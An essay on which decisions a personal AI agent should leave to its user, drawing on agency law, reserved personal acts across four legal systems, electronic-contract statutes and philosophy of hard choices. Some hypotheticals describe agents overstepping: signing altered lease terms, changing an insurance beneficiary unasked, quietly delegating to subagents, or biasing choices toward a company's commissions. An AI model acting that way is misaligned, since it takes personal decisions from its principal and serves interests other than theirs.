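# Decisions a Personal AI Agent Should Not Make for Its User

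## Principals, agents and reserved decisions

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, called its principal, using that person's accounts, data and instructions. It can buy a train ticket, for example, whereas a chatbot can only tell its user when the train leaves. As these systems improve, a principal could hand over almost any decision, but some seem like decisions a person ought to keep: how to vote, whether to marry or divorce, who inherits, whether to accept medical treatment, and whether to make commitments that nobody can undo. A reserved decision is one that only the principal may make, however capable the agent is.

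People have always acted through other people, so the problem is older than software. Most of its vocabulary comes from the law of agency and the law on people who can no longer decide for themselves.

### What personal AI agents do in late 2026

OpenAI launched its agents, which it calls dots, in September 2026 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords, and American subscribers can complete purchases inside ChatGPT once they approve them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists, among other uses, continuously watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences.

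Google made a comparable service free in six countries in November. Its Gemini assistant draws on a user's emails, calendar, passwords, files and payment cards, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). In Google's own example, Gemini phoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a service and put the appointment in the calendar in under five minutes. In *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, Revell (2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse can send emails, book travel and sell a car. Most of this comes from the companies themselves, but one user gives a similar account. In *How I'm Using AI Agents*, Caplan (2026) was testing a dozen agents, and in one week they booked his train tickets and found an important contract he had overlooked. He adds that they act without waiting for a prompt.

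The tasks people give a personal AI agent are mostly chores. But an agent that has someone's passwords, mail and payment cards can already use many of the services through which people sign contracts and give consent. What it may decide there therefore depends less and less on what it is able to do.

### Authority, capacity and surrogates

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the standard American statement of agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that an AI agent does not fit this definition because software does not agree to anything. The legal terms still describe the relationship between a user and an AI agent well enough.

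An agent has authority to act when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an employer who hands an assistant an urgent document at three in the afternoon. The document has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and the employer picks up the phone before the assistant can ask any questions. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to use FedEx, because the employer stressed the urgency and didn't say how to send the document. The agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which requires acting for the principal's benefit and putting the principal's interests ahead of its own.

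People can also grant authority in writing through a power of attorney, a document in which a principal authorises someone to act for them. For example, a person moving abroad might authorise a sister to sell the car. A power of attorney can cover nearly everything or a single transaction. The principal may revoke it at any time while mentally competent (Kapp, 2008, *Durable Power of Attorney*).

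That last condition involves capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. Someone whose money a guardian manages may still be able to decide on a divorce, and *Personal Delegations* (Boni-Saenz, 2013) collects several American cases to that effect. English law presumes capacity, and a foolish choice does not disprove it; East Sussex County Council's *Factsheet* lists both points among the five principles of the governing statute. A user who keeps making bad choices therefore still has the right to make them, even if the agent has better judgment.

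An ordinary power of attorney ends when the principal loses capacity, which is when many people would need it most. In the 1950s, American law introduced the durable power of attorney, which continues after that point. Whoever holds that power then acts as a surrogate, someone who decides for a person who lacks capacity. Boni-Saenz describes two other ways surrogates are chosen. State health care statutes rank relatives, starting with the spouse, and a court can appoint a guardian.

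Surrogates work to one of two standards:

- Substituted judgment requires the surrogate to decide as the person would have decided. A member of a religious order had said publicly that he did not want life-sustaining treatment, so a surrogate who later refuses it for him is following this standard.
- Best interests requires the surrogate to choose what is best for the person. A Wisconsin court applied it in refusing to let surgeons take a ward's kidney for his sister: he had never agreed to the operation, and he stood to gain nothing from it that would serve his interests.

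The law is patchier than this suggests. In a count that Boni-Saenz cites, 28 of 52 American jurisdictions gave guardians no standard. Eighteen used substituted judgment, usually combined with best interests, and six used best interests alone.

Surrogates guess at a person's wishes because the person can no longer decide. An AI agent does something very like this substituted judgment when it reads five years of its principal's email, infers what they would choose and acts on the inference, even though the principal can usually decide for themselves. One of the harder questions about reserved decisions is whether an accurate guess is good enough when the agent could ask. The law of surrogates gives little help, because it assumes that the person cannot decide.

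### Four things an agent may do with a decision

"Letting the agent handle it" can mean at least four things. The agent may advise on a decision, prepare it, carry it out once the principal has made it, or make it itself. Signing a lease is a useful example of the difference because the law lets a tenant delegate all of it.

Suppose a tenant wants a two-bedroom flat for under $2,000 a month. An advisory agent searches the listings, compares rents and travel times, and warns that one building has a history of complaints. It may also recommend a flat on Elm Street, but the tenant is free to ignore its advice.

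An agent that prepares the decision goes further by booking the viewing, filling in the application, attaching the payslips, asking the landlord about the deposit and giving the tenant a lease that is ready to sign. Neither the tenant nor the landlord is bound yet. Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini* describes this arrangement for smaller matters, in which Gemini builds the order or reservation and the user reviews the details and taps to confirm.

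An agent carries out a decision after the user has made it. For example, a tenant reads the lease, decides to rent the Elm Street flat at $1,900 for twelve months, and tells the agent to sign and pay the deposit. When the agent signs, it conveys the tenant's decision.

In the last arrangement, the tenant says "find me somewhere and sign for it" and learns the address afterwards. The agent has decided which flat to rent, since the tenant chose only the procedure. The tenant did authorise the result, though, and for a lease that is enough to bind the tenant.

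A reservation forbids only this last arrangement, in which the agent decides. An agent may still explain a ballot paper or draft a will, so long as the person makes the decisions. An Arkansas court drew the same distinction in a case that Boni-Saenz discusses. Joe Garrett approved a will about a week before he died in 2000. His brother Larry, who held his power of attorney, had carried his wishes from the hospital to the lawyer, and a daughter argued that the will was really Larry's. The court held that nobody can make a will for another person under a power of attorney, but it upheld this will because Larry had only passed on Joe's wishes.

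Most cases are less clear-cut, because each of the three permitted arrangements can gradually become the forbidden one. An agent giving advice may show a tenant only four of the 300 flats on the market, which leaves the tenant a real but small choice. This does little harm if the agent filtered by the tenant's own criteria, but more if it ranked the flats by something the tenant never mentioned and cannot see. When the agent handles preparation, the lease reaches the tenant with a term, a break clause and a renewal option that somebody has already chosen, and a tenant who signs without reading has chosen none of them. Approving an agent's proposal without judging it is rubber-stamping, in which the user formally makes the decision but exercises very little judgement.

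Limiting an agent to carrying out decisions does not entirely remove the risk, because even under detailed instructions an agent "must decide what to do at the time the agent takes action", in the words of the *Restatement*'s commentary, which Desai and Riedl quote. The assistant with the urgent document, for example, had to choose a carrier. If the landlord on Elm Street asks on the day of signing for eighteen months instead of twelve, an agent that signs anyway is making a decision the tenant never made.

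A workable test of who made a decision is to list the main points it depends on and ask who settled them. For a lease, these are roughly the flat, the rent, the length of the term and whether to sign at all. An agent can choose the payment method without taking the decision away from the user. Standing instructions vary in how much they leave to the agent. "Sign for the Elm Street flat if the rent is $1,900 or less" leaves almost nothing open, whereas "sign for anything reasonable" leaves nearly everything. The test does not give a sharp boundary, and people will disagree about which points belong on the list for a marriage or an operation, but it at least moves the argument away from who carried out the final step.

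### What a reservation is, and what resembles one

Two other things can keep a decision with the human, and both are easy to confuse with a reservation.

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must stop until the principal agrees, such as Gemini's confirmation tap. It exists because the agent may have picked the wrong size, date or restaurant. The case for a gate therefore weakens as the agent improves, and a gate is worth keeping only while the mistakes it catches would do more harm than the interruptions. According to Newsroom America, Google already lets users set a hard spending cap in advance, which limits the damage from a mistake without stopping to ask the user.

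A gate differs from a reservation in that it would be unnecessary if the agent never erred about what its principal wants. With such an agent, a confirmation screen for groceries would be a nuisance, but if voting is a reserved decision, the ballot would still belong to the voter. The two can look identical on a phone, with the same summary and button, and a gate can be used to enforce a reservation. But a designer who mistakes a reservation for a gate will remove it as soon as the error rate looks low enough.

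High stakes do not determine which of the two applies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) reports that people tend not to delegate very high-stakes tasks because the consequences are severe and agents are unreliable. Both reasons concern the risk of error. A person who keeps a decision for these reasons should delegate it once the agent errs less often than they do, unless there is another reason to keep it.

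Tasks that people like doing themselves can also be mistaken for reserved decisions. Many people prefer to choose their own curtains or plan their own holidays, and would be irritated if an agent did so uninvited. But they can delegate these tasks whenever they like, and take them back later, without breaking any rule. A reserved decision stays with the principal even if they want to delegate it. If voting is reserved, an agent should not follow a voter's instruction to "pick whoever I'd like best", even though the instruction is clear.

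The liability paper also observes that a human agent may sense from the sensitivity of the information that a task should not be delegated, while an AI agent may not sense this without clear instructions. Newer models may well be better at this. But an agent that works out for itself which decisions are reserved has some control over its own limits, so it seems safer for somebody else to draw up the list.

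Reservations also differ in what happens when the principal cannot decide. Under an absolute reservation, nobody else may decide even then. In England and Wales, for example, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) does not permit anyone to consent to marriage or sexual relations on another person's behalf, or to decide how that person votes in a public election or referendum. Under a conditional reservation, someone else may decide once the principal no longer can. Medical treatment is the usual example. Patients decide for themselves while they have capacity, and may also choose someone to decide for them if they lose it. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains how they can do this through a lasting power of attorney, the English counterpart of a durable power of attorney.

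When a person loses capacity, a conditional reservation passes the decision to someone else, while an absolute one leaves it unmade, so the person stays unmarried or casts no vote. Boni-Saenz objects that courts which call a decision too personal to delegate confuse nondelegation with nondecision, because a rule meant to protect a choice ensures that nobody makes it. This objection applies only after capacity is lost, so it gives no reason to let an agent, human or artificial, decide for a principal who still can. For AI, a conditional reservation raises the question of whether the substitute decision-maker must be human.

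Three questions remain. Which decisions should a principal keep, and which of those should they keep without exception? Why should the principal keep these decisions once an agent makes fewer mistakes than they do? And how can anyone hold an agent to these limits when the principal may be happy to approve whatever it has prepared?

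## The legal rule that some acts must be done in person

The law already requires people to make some decisions themselves, but its general rule is that they may do through an agent whatever they may lawfully do on their own. The Latin maxim is *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which means that someone who acts through another person has acted. A landlord whose manager signs a lease has let the flat, and a shareholder whose proxy votes at the annual meeting has voted. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* even accepts proxies that the shareholder cannot revoke, where legislation allows them.

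An agent needs very little ability. Under the *Restatement*, any person can ordinarily act for another, and the agent's legal capacity affects only the agent's own duties and liabilities. A seventeen-year-old who could back out of most of her own contracts can still sell her father's car for him if he asks her to.

Courts make an exception for acts that call for personal performance. In a passage that Boni-Saenz quotes, the Arkansas court that upheld Joe Garrett's will said that such a requirement can come from the nature of the act, public policy or a contract. For example, an opera house that has contracted with a particular soprano can turn away the understudy she sends, although it could also agree to take her. When the requirement comes from public policy or the nature of the act, the people involved cannot waive it.

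Section 3.04(3) of the *Restatement* covers what happens if someone delegates such an act anyway. Whatever the agent does in the principal's place "does not constitute performance by the principal". Suppose a witness sends a friend to swear an affidavit, a written statement made on oath. However exact the instructions were, the witness has not sworn the affidavit, though nobody has necessarily committed an offence. If an agent buys the wrong car, the principal can usually fix this by approving the purchase afterwards. Later approval should not help the witness, because the friend already had permission.

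The section doesn't list the acts that can't be delegated, and "the nature of the act" gives little guidance. New York's Attorney General had to apply that test in the 1980s, when the state's health commissioner asked whether a durable power of attorney could cover medical decisions. The opinion, which Cetient reproduces, lists decisions that New York courts had found too personal for anyone to make on behalf of a person without capacity. They include whether to sue for divorce, whether a surviving spouse should claim their legally guaranteed share of an estate, and whether to change the beneficiary of a life insurance policy. Changing a beneficiary takes a few minutes on an insurer's website, so a personal AI agent could easily do it while organizing someone's finances. But the change determines who gets the money when the policyholder dies, much as a will does.

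The Attorney General thought it imprudent to rely on a durable power for medical decisions in general, and left any extension to the legislature. The principal could, however, appoint someone to communicate a refusal of treatment the principal had already decided on. The exception therefore bars an agent from making the decision but not from communicating it, as in the Garrett case. Pennsylvania and California had by then expressly allowed what the New York opinion doubted, and by 2013, according to Boni-Saenz, every state had a statute on health care powers of attorney or an equivalent. Legislatures decided that patients needed someone to make medical decisions for them, even though those decisions were no less personal than they had been thirty years earlier. This suggests that the nature of an act explains less about these rules than the courts' language implies.

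### The lists in four legal systems

Some legislatures specify which acts people must do themselves. Queensland has one of the longest lists. Its Powers of Attorney Act 1998 currently defines fifteen "special personal matters" that cannot be delegated under an enduring power of attorney, the Australian counterpart of a durable one. England and Wales put their exclusions in sections 27 to 29 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. France uses a general category with examples. Article 458 of the French Civil Code bars anyone from assisting or representing a protected person in acts "whose nature implies strictly personal consent".

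Article 19c of the Swiss civil code, in force since 2013, protects "strictly personal rights" but doesn't name any, according to the unofficial translation in Lawbrary's *Swiss Civil Code*. Courts and scholars have to work out which rights qualify, so the table leaves Switzerland out.

| Decision | Queensland, schedule 2 | England and Wales, sections 27 and 29 | France, article 458 |
|---|---|---|---|
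| Voting in a public election or referendum | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Entering a marriage or civil partnership | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Ending a marriage | Not listed | Only consent to a divorce based on two years' separation | Not listed |
| Ending a civil partnership | Listed | Only consent to a dissolution based on two years' separation | Not listed |
| Sexual relations | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
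| Consent to a child's adoption | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Consent to one's own adoption | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Parental authority over a child's person | Not listed as such | Exercising parental responsibilities, except over the child's property | Listed |
| Declaring a child's birth, recognising or naming the child | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Surrogacy and assisted reproduction | Surrogacy arrangements and parentage orders | Consents under the fertility statutes of 1990 and 2008 | Not listed |
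| Making or revoking a will | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Making or revoking a power of attorney | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Pleading to a criminal charge | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Changing one's registered sex | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Consent to a child's adoption is the only decision that appears in all three columns. Voting and marriage appear in two, and wills in one. Most of the acts that recur change who a person's family is, and the columns include almost no financial decisions. Queensland, for example, lets an attorney sell the principal's house, which for many people would be the largest transaction of their lives.

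A blank does not mean that a decision can be delegated. The French list only gives examples of a wider category, and other parts of French law govern marriage and wills. In England, a court can make a will for someone who lacks capacity, under a different part of the Act. Queensland's schedule omits divorce and consent to a sexual relationship, but *Powers of enduring attorneys*, a guide from the community legal service LawRight, includes both among the things an attorney cannot decide.

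Queensland lets an attorney for personal matters decide where the principal lives and with whom, whether and where the principal works, what they eat and wear, and who may visit them. Many people would find it more intrusive to have someone else choose their housemates than to have someone else plead guilty to a parking offence for them. Nearly all the acts reserved for the principal change a person's legal status, or a child's, or exercise a right that the state gives to that person by name. They are not simply the most intimate decisions or those with the greatest effect on daily life.

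Queensland's list has also grown. The version published in August 2020 had nine items (Queensland Government, 2020). The six additions cover criminal pleas, cultural recognition orders under a law on Torres Strait Islander child rearing, and four kinds of application about the registered sex or recognised details of the principal or the principal's child. All four applications are made under a 2023 statute on registering births and deaths. When legislators create a new way to change someone's legal status, they can decide at the same time whether an attorney may use it. They could do the same for decisions that nobody had reason to list before AI agents existed.

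An attorney in Queensland also cannot make or revoke a power of attorney for the principal. This item protects the others on the list because it leaves the choice of who decides with the principal. The *Restatement* has a weaker rule for ordinary agents, who may appoint a subagent only if they have actual or apparent authority to do so. AI agents often hand parts of a task to other AI agents, and a user who agreed to the first may not know about the rest. A rule like Queensland's would at least stop an agent from passing on the power to decide.

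All four texts regulate attorneys, guardians and courts, and deal mainly with people who cannot decide for themselves or whom a court has placed under protection. Most of them don't apply to a capable adult who wants software to choose her candidate, and the general exception in agency law covers her instead. The lists are still good evidence of what legislators regard as personal. If nobody may choose a candidate for a voter who has lost capacity, it would be odd to argue that a capable voter may delegate the choice because voting is an ordinary errand. This is an argument by analogy, however, and it leaves room for special rules, such as those that let a proxy cast an absent voter's ballot.

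### Which reservations are absolute

Section 27 of the English Act is the clearest absolute reservation of the four. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, nobody can ever make the decisions it covers under the Act for a person who lacks capacity. For example, an attorney cannot consent to the adoption of that person's child, and the Court of Protection can neither consent nor appoint a deputy to do so. The adoption can still go ahead, because adoption law has separate rules for dispensing with a parent's consent. It then proceeds openly without that consent, instead of with consent supplied by someone else. Similarly, if a user never answers an AI agent's question about a reserved decision, the honest record is that the user did not answer, even if the agent could predict the reply very accurately.

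Section 28 appears under the same heading of excluded decisions, but unlike sections 27 and 29, it does not reserve a decision for the patient. It prevents anyone from using the Act to authorise psychiatric treatment that Part 4 of the Mental Health Act regulates. Part 4 has its own rules, which allow doctors to treat some detained patients without their consent.

French law deals with the two kinds of reservation in separate articles. Article 458 bars both representation and assistance for strictly personal acts, and only a special statutory provision can make an exception. In French guardianship law, assistance means that the protected person acts jointly with a protector. The protector therefore has no say in a strictly personal act, not even a veto. The rule does not stop a friend from explaining a form, because that is not assistance in this technical sense.

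Under *Article 459*, the protected person makes other personal decisions alone as far as their condition allows. If they cannot make an informed decision alone, a judge or family council may provide for assistance, and if assistance is not enough, may authorise someone to represent them. These decisions are therefore reserved to the person only conditionally, but assistance lets them keep taking part after they can no longer decide alone.

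Article 19c of the Swiss code makes the same distinction. People who are capable of judgement exercise their strictly personal rights themselves, even if they lack the general legal capacity to make binding contracts. If someone is not capable of judgement, a legal representative acts for them, unless the right is so personal that the law excludes all representation. A guardian who controls a person's bank account therefore does not automatically gain the power to make their personal decisions, and the law bars anyone else from making some of those decisions.

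In Queensland, attorneys cannot decide any special personal matters, but LawRight notes that the state's civil tribunal or Supreme Court may authorise some of them. The same is true of some "special health matters", which include sterilisation, electroconvulsive therapy and tissue donation by a living person. The principal can also leave directions in advance about these health matters. An advance direction is the principal's own decision, which someone else carries out later, so it complies with even a strict rule that the principal must decide in person. A user could leave similar instructions with an AI agent, provided the instructions settle the matter and do not leave the agent to work out what the user would have wanted.

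### Whether an AI agent counts as a proxy

All these rules assume that the stand-in is a human being, or at least a legal person such as a company. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the third *Restatement* as its sole Reporter, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI agent does not qualify. Mik's review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), quotes her description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In her view, it is not the common law agent of either the developer or the user.

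DeMott starts from the definition of agency, which requires two consenting persons. An agent must also answer for losses, so it needs assets of its own. Software has no legal capacity and owns nothing. On this view, an AI agent is legally a tool, even if it runs for a week without instructions.

Other scholars make more use of agency law. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to identify and describe the problems AI agents create, and *AI Agents and the Law* points out that underspecified instructions are a problem in both computer science and law. These views conflict less than the titles suggest, because an engineer can learn from the duty of loyalty when designing an agent, whatever a court decides about the agent's legal status. But legal status matters a good deal for reserved decisions, and DeMott's view has an awkward consequence.

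In the life insurance example, a divorced man might tell a friend who holds his power of attorney to "sort out my insurance", and the friend might replace the man's former wife with his sister as beneficiary. Under the reasoning of the old New York cases, the change could be challenged because the decision was too personal for the friend to make, though those cases concerned people without capacity, so the man's own position is less certain. The man might instead give the same instruction to an AI agent, which logs in with his password and makes the same change. If the AI agent is a tool, the change looks like the man's own act, because people themselves do what they use their tools to do. Section 3.04(3) of the *Restatement* would not apply, because it covers performance by an agent and a tool is not an agent in the legal sense.

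DeMott's view is meant to keep users and developers responsible for what their software does, and it works well for debts and damages. But for decisions that the law requires people to make in person, it may treat a choice the user never made as the user's own. A ban on proxies would then not apply, because the software would not count as a proxy.

This argument is limited because many personal acts require an intention, and using a tool does not supply one that the user never had. A will is invalid if the person who signed it did not mean it as a will, and a marriage requires consent to marry a particular person. The man in the example intended to have his insurance put in order, but he had no intention about his sister. If he had said "pick whoever you think best", he would have intended the agent to choose, and a court would have to decide whether so general an intention is enough for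 a personal act. It is plainly enough for buying groceries and seems plainly not enough for choosing a spouse. Choosing a life insurance beneficiary falls somewhere between.

How far a rule covers AI also depends on its wording. Queensland limits what attorneys may do, and LawRight defines an attorney as a person. Section 29 of the English Act appears broader because it refers to a decision made "on behalf of a person" without specifying who makes it. But it works by withholding permission that the rest of the Act might otherwise give, and the Act gives software none.

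Rules about what the person must do work much better against AI agents than bans on proxies, because they apply without anyone having to settle what an AI agent is. Lawyers call such a rule a formality, meaning a form that the law requires for an act to be valid, such as witnesses, set words or presence. If both partners must stand before a registrar and declare their consent, the wedding is invalid when one of them stays at home, whether a relative or an AI agent takes their place. A formality does not prove that the person thought about the decision, since people can recite words and sign papers that somebody else prepared. But it does ensure that they took part, which a ban on proxies cannot guarantee if the AI agent counts as a tool.

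DeMott would still apply some agency doctrines to AI, chiefly to protect outsiders. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is liable when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that an agent has authority. Mik doubts that the doctrine fits AI, since people dealing with a shopping bot may see only the shop. A Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. Mik adds that if the bot is a tool, its user is liable without the doctrine. Whoever is right, apparent authority determines who bears a loss, and it should not let people delegate acts that the law requires them to do in person.

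DeMott raises another difficulty with recognising AI agents as legal agents. The law treats principals as knowing what their agents know, if it is material to the agents' duties. A user could then count as knowing everything relevant that the software had processed. That might be convenient in a commercial lawsuit, but it would be perverse for a personal decision, because a patient whose agent had read a forty-page consent form could be taken to know the risks in it.

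### Contracts made by software

American law has allowed software to form contracts for about 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". This definition covers a vending system and probably also a personal AI agent.

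Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other, even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, as when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the website will then complete the sale. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent in the *Restatement*'s sense. The model law's commentary treats it as a tool and holds its user responsible for the results, which is essentially DeMott's position. The commentary also anticipated that AI might one day act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" with that possibility in mind.

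The Future of Privacy Forum explains that UETA lets individuals void a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even one they made themselves. Companies cannot remove this protection in their terms of service, so they add confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on the size of purchases. This gives companies a legal reason as well as a practical one for many of the approval gates in shopping agents. These gates would satisfy the statute equally well if the user had no views on the purchase.

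The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 gives electronic signatures and records legal effect nationwide, but both it and UETA exclude certain subjects. E-SIGN also allows a contract to be formed through an electronic agent if the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

| Subject | UETA, model text | E-SIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Wills, codicils (amendments to wills) and trusts created by will | Excluded | Excluded |
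| Adoption, divorce and other family law | No express exclusion | Excluded |
| Most of the Uniform Commercial Code, apart from sales and leases of goods | Excluded | Excluded |
| Court orders, notices and official court documents | No express exclusion | Excluded |
| Notices of utility shut-off, of eviction or foreclosure from a main home, of the loss of health or life insurance, and of dangerous products | No express exclusion | Excluded |
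| Documents that must travel with hazardous materials | No express exclusion | Excluded |
| Consent to medical treatment | No express exclusion | No express exclusion |
| Voting | No express exclusion | No express exclusion |

UETA also excludes transactions governed by a separate model law on software contracts, and lets each state add its own exclusions. It applies only to transactions, which it defines as dealings between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs. Wedding vows hardly fit that definition, so UETA probably doesn't cover them, even though the family law entry in the UETA column is blank.

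Only the table's exclusions for wills and family law overlap with reserved decisions; the others have different purposes. Congress kept eviction notices on paper because a family could lose its home over an unopened email, and a hazardous load needs documents that a driver or firefighter can find. The exclusions are therefore a poor guide to which acts are too personal for a machine, especially since neither statute mentions medical consent or voting.

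An exclusion from UETA or E-SIGN is also weaker than a prohibition. The act does not validate the electronic version, and the older law on the subject continues to apply. If that law requires a will on paper with two witnesses, an AI agent acting alone cannot make one. But a state may change the older law, and several now accept electronic wills under statutes with their own signing and witnessing requirements, which are then the only protection.

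Much remains open in the insurance example. E-SIGN expressly applies to the insurance business, so an electronic form is no obstacle to changing a beneficiary. The old cases that treat the choice as personal were about human representatives and may not cover software. The man's sister therefore has a fair chance of keeping the money.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several American states have considered declaring that AI is not a person, and Ohio's House Bill 469 is among the most detailed proposals. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), prepared for the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the bill would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and deny them any form of legal personhood. An AI system could not own property, serve as a company director or be the spouse of a human or another AI system. Any attempt to marry an AI system or appoint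 one to a management role would be void. The system's user or owner, and in some cases its developer or manufacturer, would be responsible for harm it caused.

This is still a bill. Representative Claggett introduced it in September 2025, and the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* page showed it in a House committee in late November 2026. Neither chamber had passed it. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the legislature's two-year term ends at the close of 2026.

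Three other states have enacted shorter rules. In 2022, Idaho barred personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. In 2023, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person. In 2024, Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land and bodies of water, among other things.

None of these measures, enacted or proposed, requires a human to make a decision personally. They prevent an AI system from holding its own rights, whereas a personal AI agent exercises its user's rights. The Ohio bill, for example, would void a marriage between a person and a chatbot, but it does not address letting a chatbot choose one's spouse. Because such laws confirm that AI is not a person, they also strengthen the argument that it cannot be a proxy, which may slightly widen the gap that DeMott's view opens.

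Closing that gap would require a rule on the user's own part in the decision. A legislature could require policyholders to choose the beneficiary personally, and make a choice by software as ineffective as a choice by an attorney. A breach would be hard to prove because the insurer receives the same password and completed form whether the policyholder or the software made the choice.

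## Arguments for and against reserving a decision

A rule that policyholders must choose a beneficiary personally would inconvenience people who would rather leave it to software, so it needs a reason. Suppose a divorced man's agent names his sister, and he would have named her himself if he had thought about it. He gets the same result and saves ten minutes. Anyone who still thinks he should have made the choice himself has to explain what was wrong with letting the agent make it.

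Judges and philosophers have offered five explanations:

- Nobody else can know what the person wants.
- Agents abuse trust or serve someone else.
- Some choices have no best answer until the person commits to one.
- People cannot give away certain powers without damaging themselves.
- Other people sometimes have a claim to the person's own act.

One way to test the arguments for reserving a decision is to imagine an agent without faults. It perfectly predicts what its principal would choose after thinking the matter over, always chooses that, and is loyal to nobody else. Arguments that still apply to this agent are reasons to reserve the decision. The rest are about mistakes or misconduct, which approval gates and other safeguards can address.

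### Ignorance and disloyalty

When courts call a decision too personal to delegate, they often mean that a stand-in would get it wrong. A Connecticut judge gave this as one reason for refusing to let two daughters seek a divorce for their father, who had Alzheimer's disease, though an appeal court reversed the ruling. Boni-Saenz finds two ideas behind this language. A person's preferences may be idiosyncratic, like a taste for bitter drinks, and make sense only to that person. They may also be hidden, because people decide in private whether to divorce or refuse treatment, and most do so rarely if at all. A relative who has seen someone decide once may not know why, and so cannot tell what they would do in a new situation.

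In *Expanding Surrogate Decisionmaking* (2014), a Jotwell review of Boni-Saenz's article, Maldonado adds that people's preferences often change when they face the actual situation. A woman who always said she would leave an unfaithful husband may find that she wants to stay. If she did not know this in advance, a surrogate could hardly have known it either.

None of this applies to the faultless agent, which would also predict the change of heart. Researchers have begun to measure how close real systems come by testing predictions of votes and treatment wishes. Boni-Saenz also replies that if nobody can tell what a person would want, a surrogate can fall back on the person's best interests, which doesn't require better prediction. When the user is capable of deciding, an agent that is unsure can ask.

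Disloyalty is also assumed away, but it is a serious problem with real agents. Maldonado points out that a guardian who is also the caregiver may choose whatever makes the work easier, and that professional guardians may have a profit motive. A company that runs an AI agent could have similar interests, for example if it earned commission on insurance. Its agent might also serve millions of people, so a bias too small for any one of them to notice could push many decisions the same way.

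Boni-Saenz warns against basing law on horror stories about surrogates. He treats how much abuse occurs as an empirical question, and would require guardians with a conflict of interest to get a court's approval in advance. The equivalents for AI are audits, spending limits and approval gates, which people can relax as the evidence improves. But a user cannot easily verify that an agent is loyal. Where a betrayal would be permanent and hard to detect, it seems sensible for the user to keep the decision until somebody can verify the agent's loyalty, which could take a long time.

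### Choices with no best answer

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that even perfect knowledge leaves a person something to do when choosing. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies this account to AI with the example of someone deciding whether to work as a musician or an accountant. Only financial security and artistic pleasure matter in this choice. Accounting offers more security and music more pleasure, and after careful thought neither seems better overall.

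It is tempting to conclude that the two careers are equally good, in which case tossing a coin would do. But suppose the accounting job now pays another $500 a year. If the careers had been equally good, any improvement to one should settle the matter, and $500 may well not settle this. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Neither accounting nor music is better overall.
2. Accounting with the raise is better than accounting without it.
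3. Accounting with the raise is still not better than music.
4. If accounting and music were equally good, anything better than accounting would also be better than music. Steps 2 and 3 contradict that, so the two careers are not equally good.

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls this the Small Improvement Argument. Her version compares lemon sorbet with apple pie, and the small improvement is whipped cream on the pie rather than a raise. She concludes that two options can be on a par, which is a different relation from "better", "worse" or "equally good".

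Chang describes the difference in value between two options by its size and by which option, if either, it favours. If one option is better, the difference favours that option. If the options are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, there is a difference, but it favours neither. This can happen when two options have roughly similar value overall but are very unlike each other, as the two careers are.

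Many of a person's reasons come from facts outside their will, such as a job's salary. When these reasons leave two options on a par, Chang thinks the person can create a further reason by committing to some feature of one option, much as people commit to a partner or a cause. Of two people facing the same facts, one may commit to artistic pleasure and have most reason to become a musician, while the other may commit to security and have most reason to become an accountant, and neither has made a mistake.

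Kozlovski concludes that people act as detectives in ordinary decisions and as authors in hard ones. He grants that an algorithm that picks a career would be easy to write, but objects that anyone who followed it would give up the power to shape who they are. He also rejects two simpler criteria for what to delegate. High stakes cannot be the criterion, because people already let software trade stocks and drive cars. It is also not enough that a decision is personal, because if there were a correct answer about someone's ideal job, it would be absurd to ignore it for that reason.

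This argument applies even to the faultless agent. The agent can predict that its user would commit to music, but if it enrols her at a conservatoire before she does, she never makes the commitment, so the reason it would have created does not exist. According to Chang, what a commitment achieves depends entirely on the person's own will. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) similarly argue that fully autonomous robots lack this power to create reasons.

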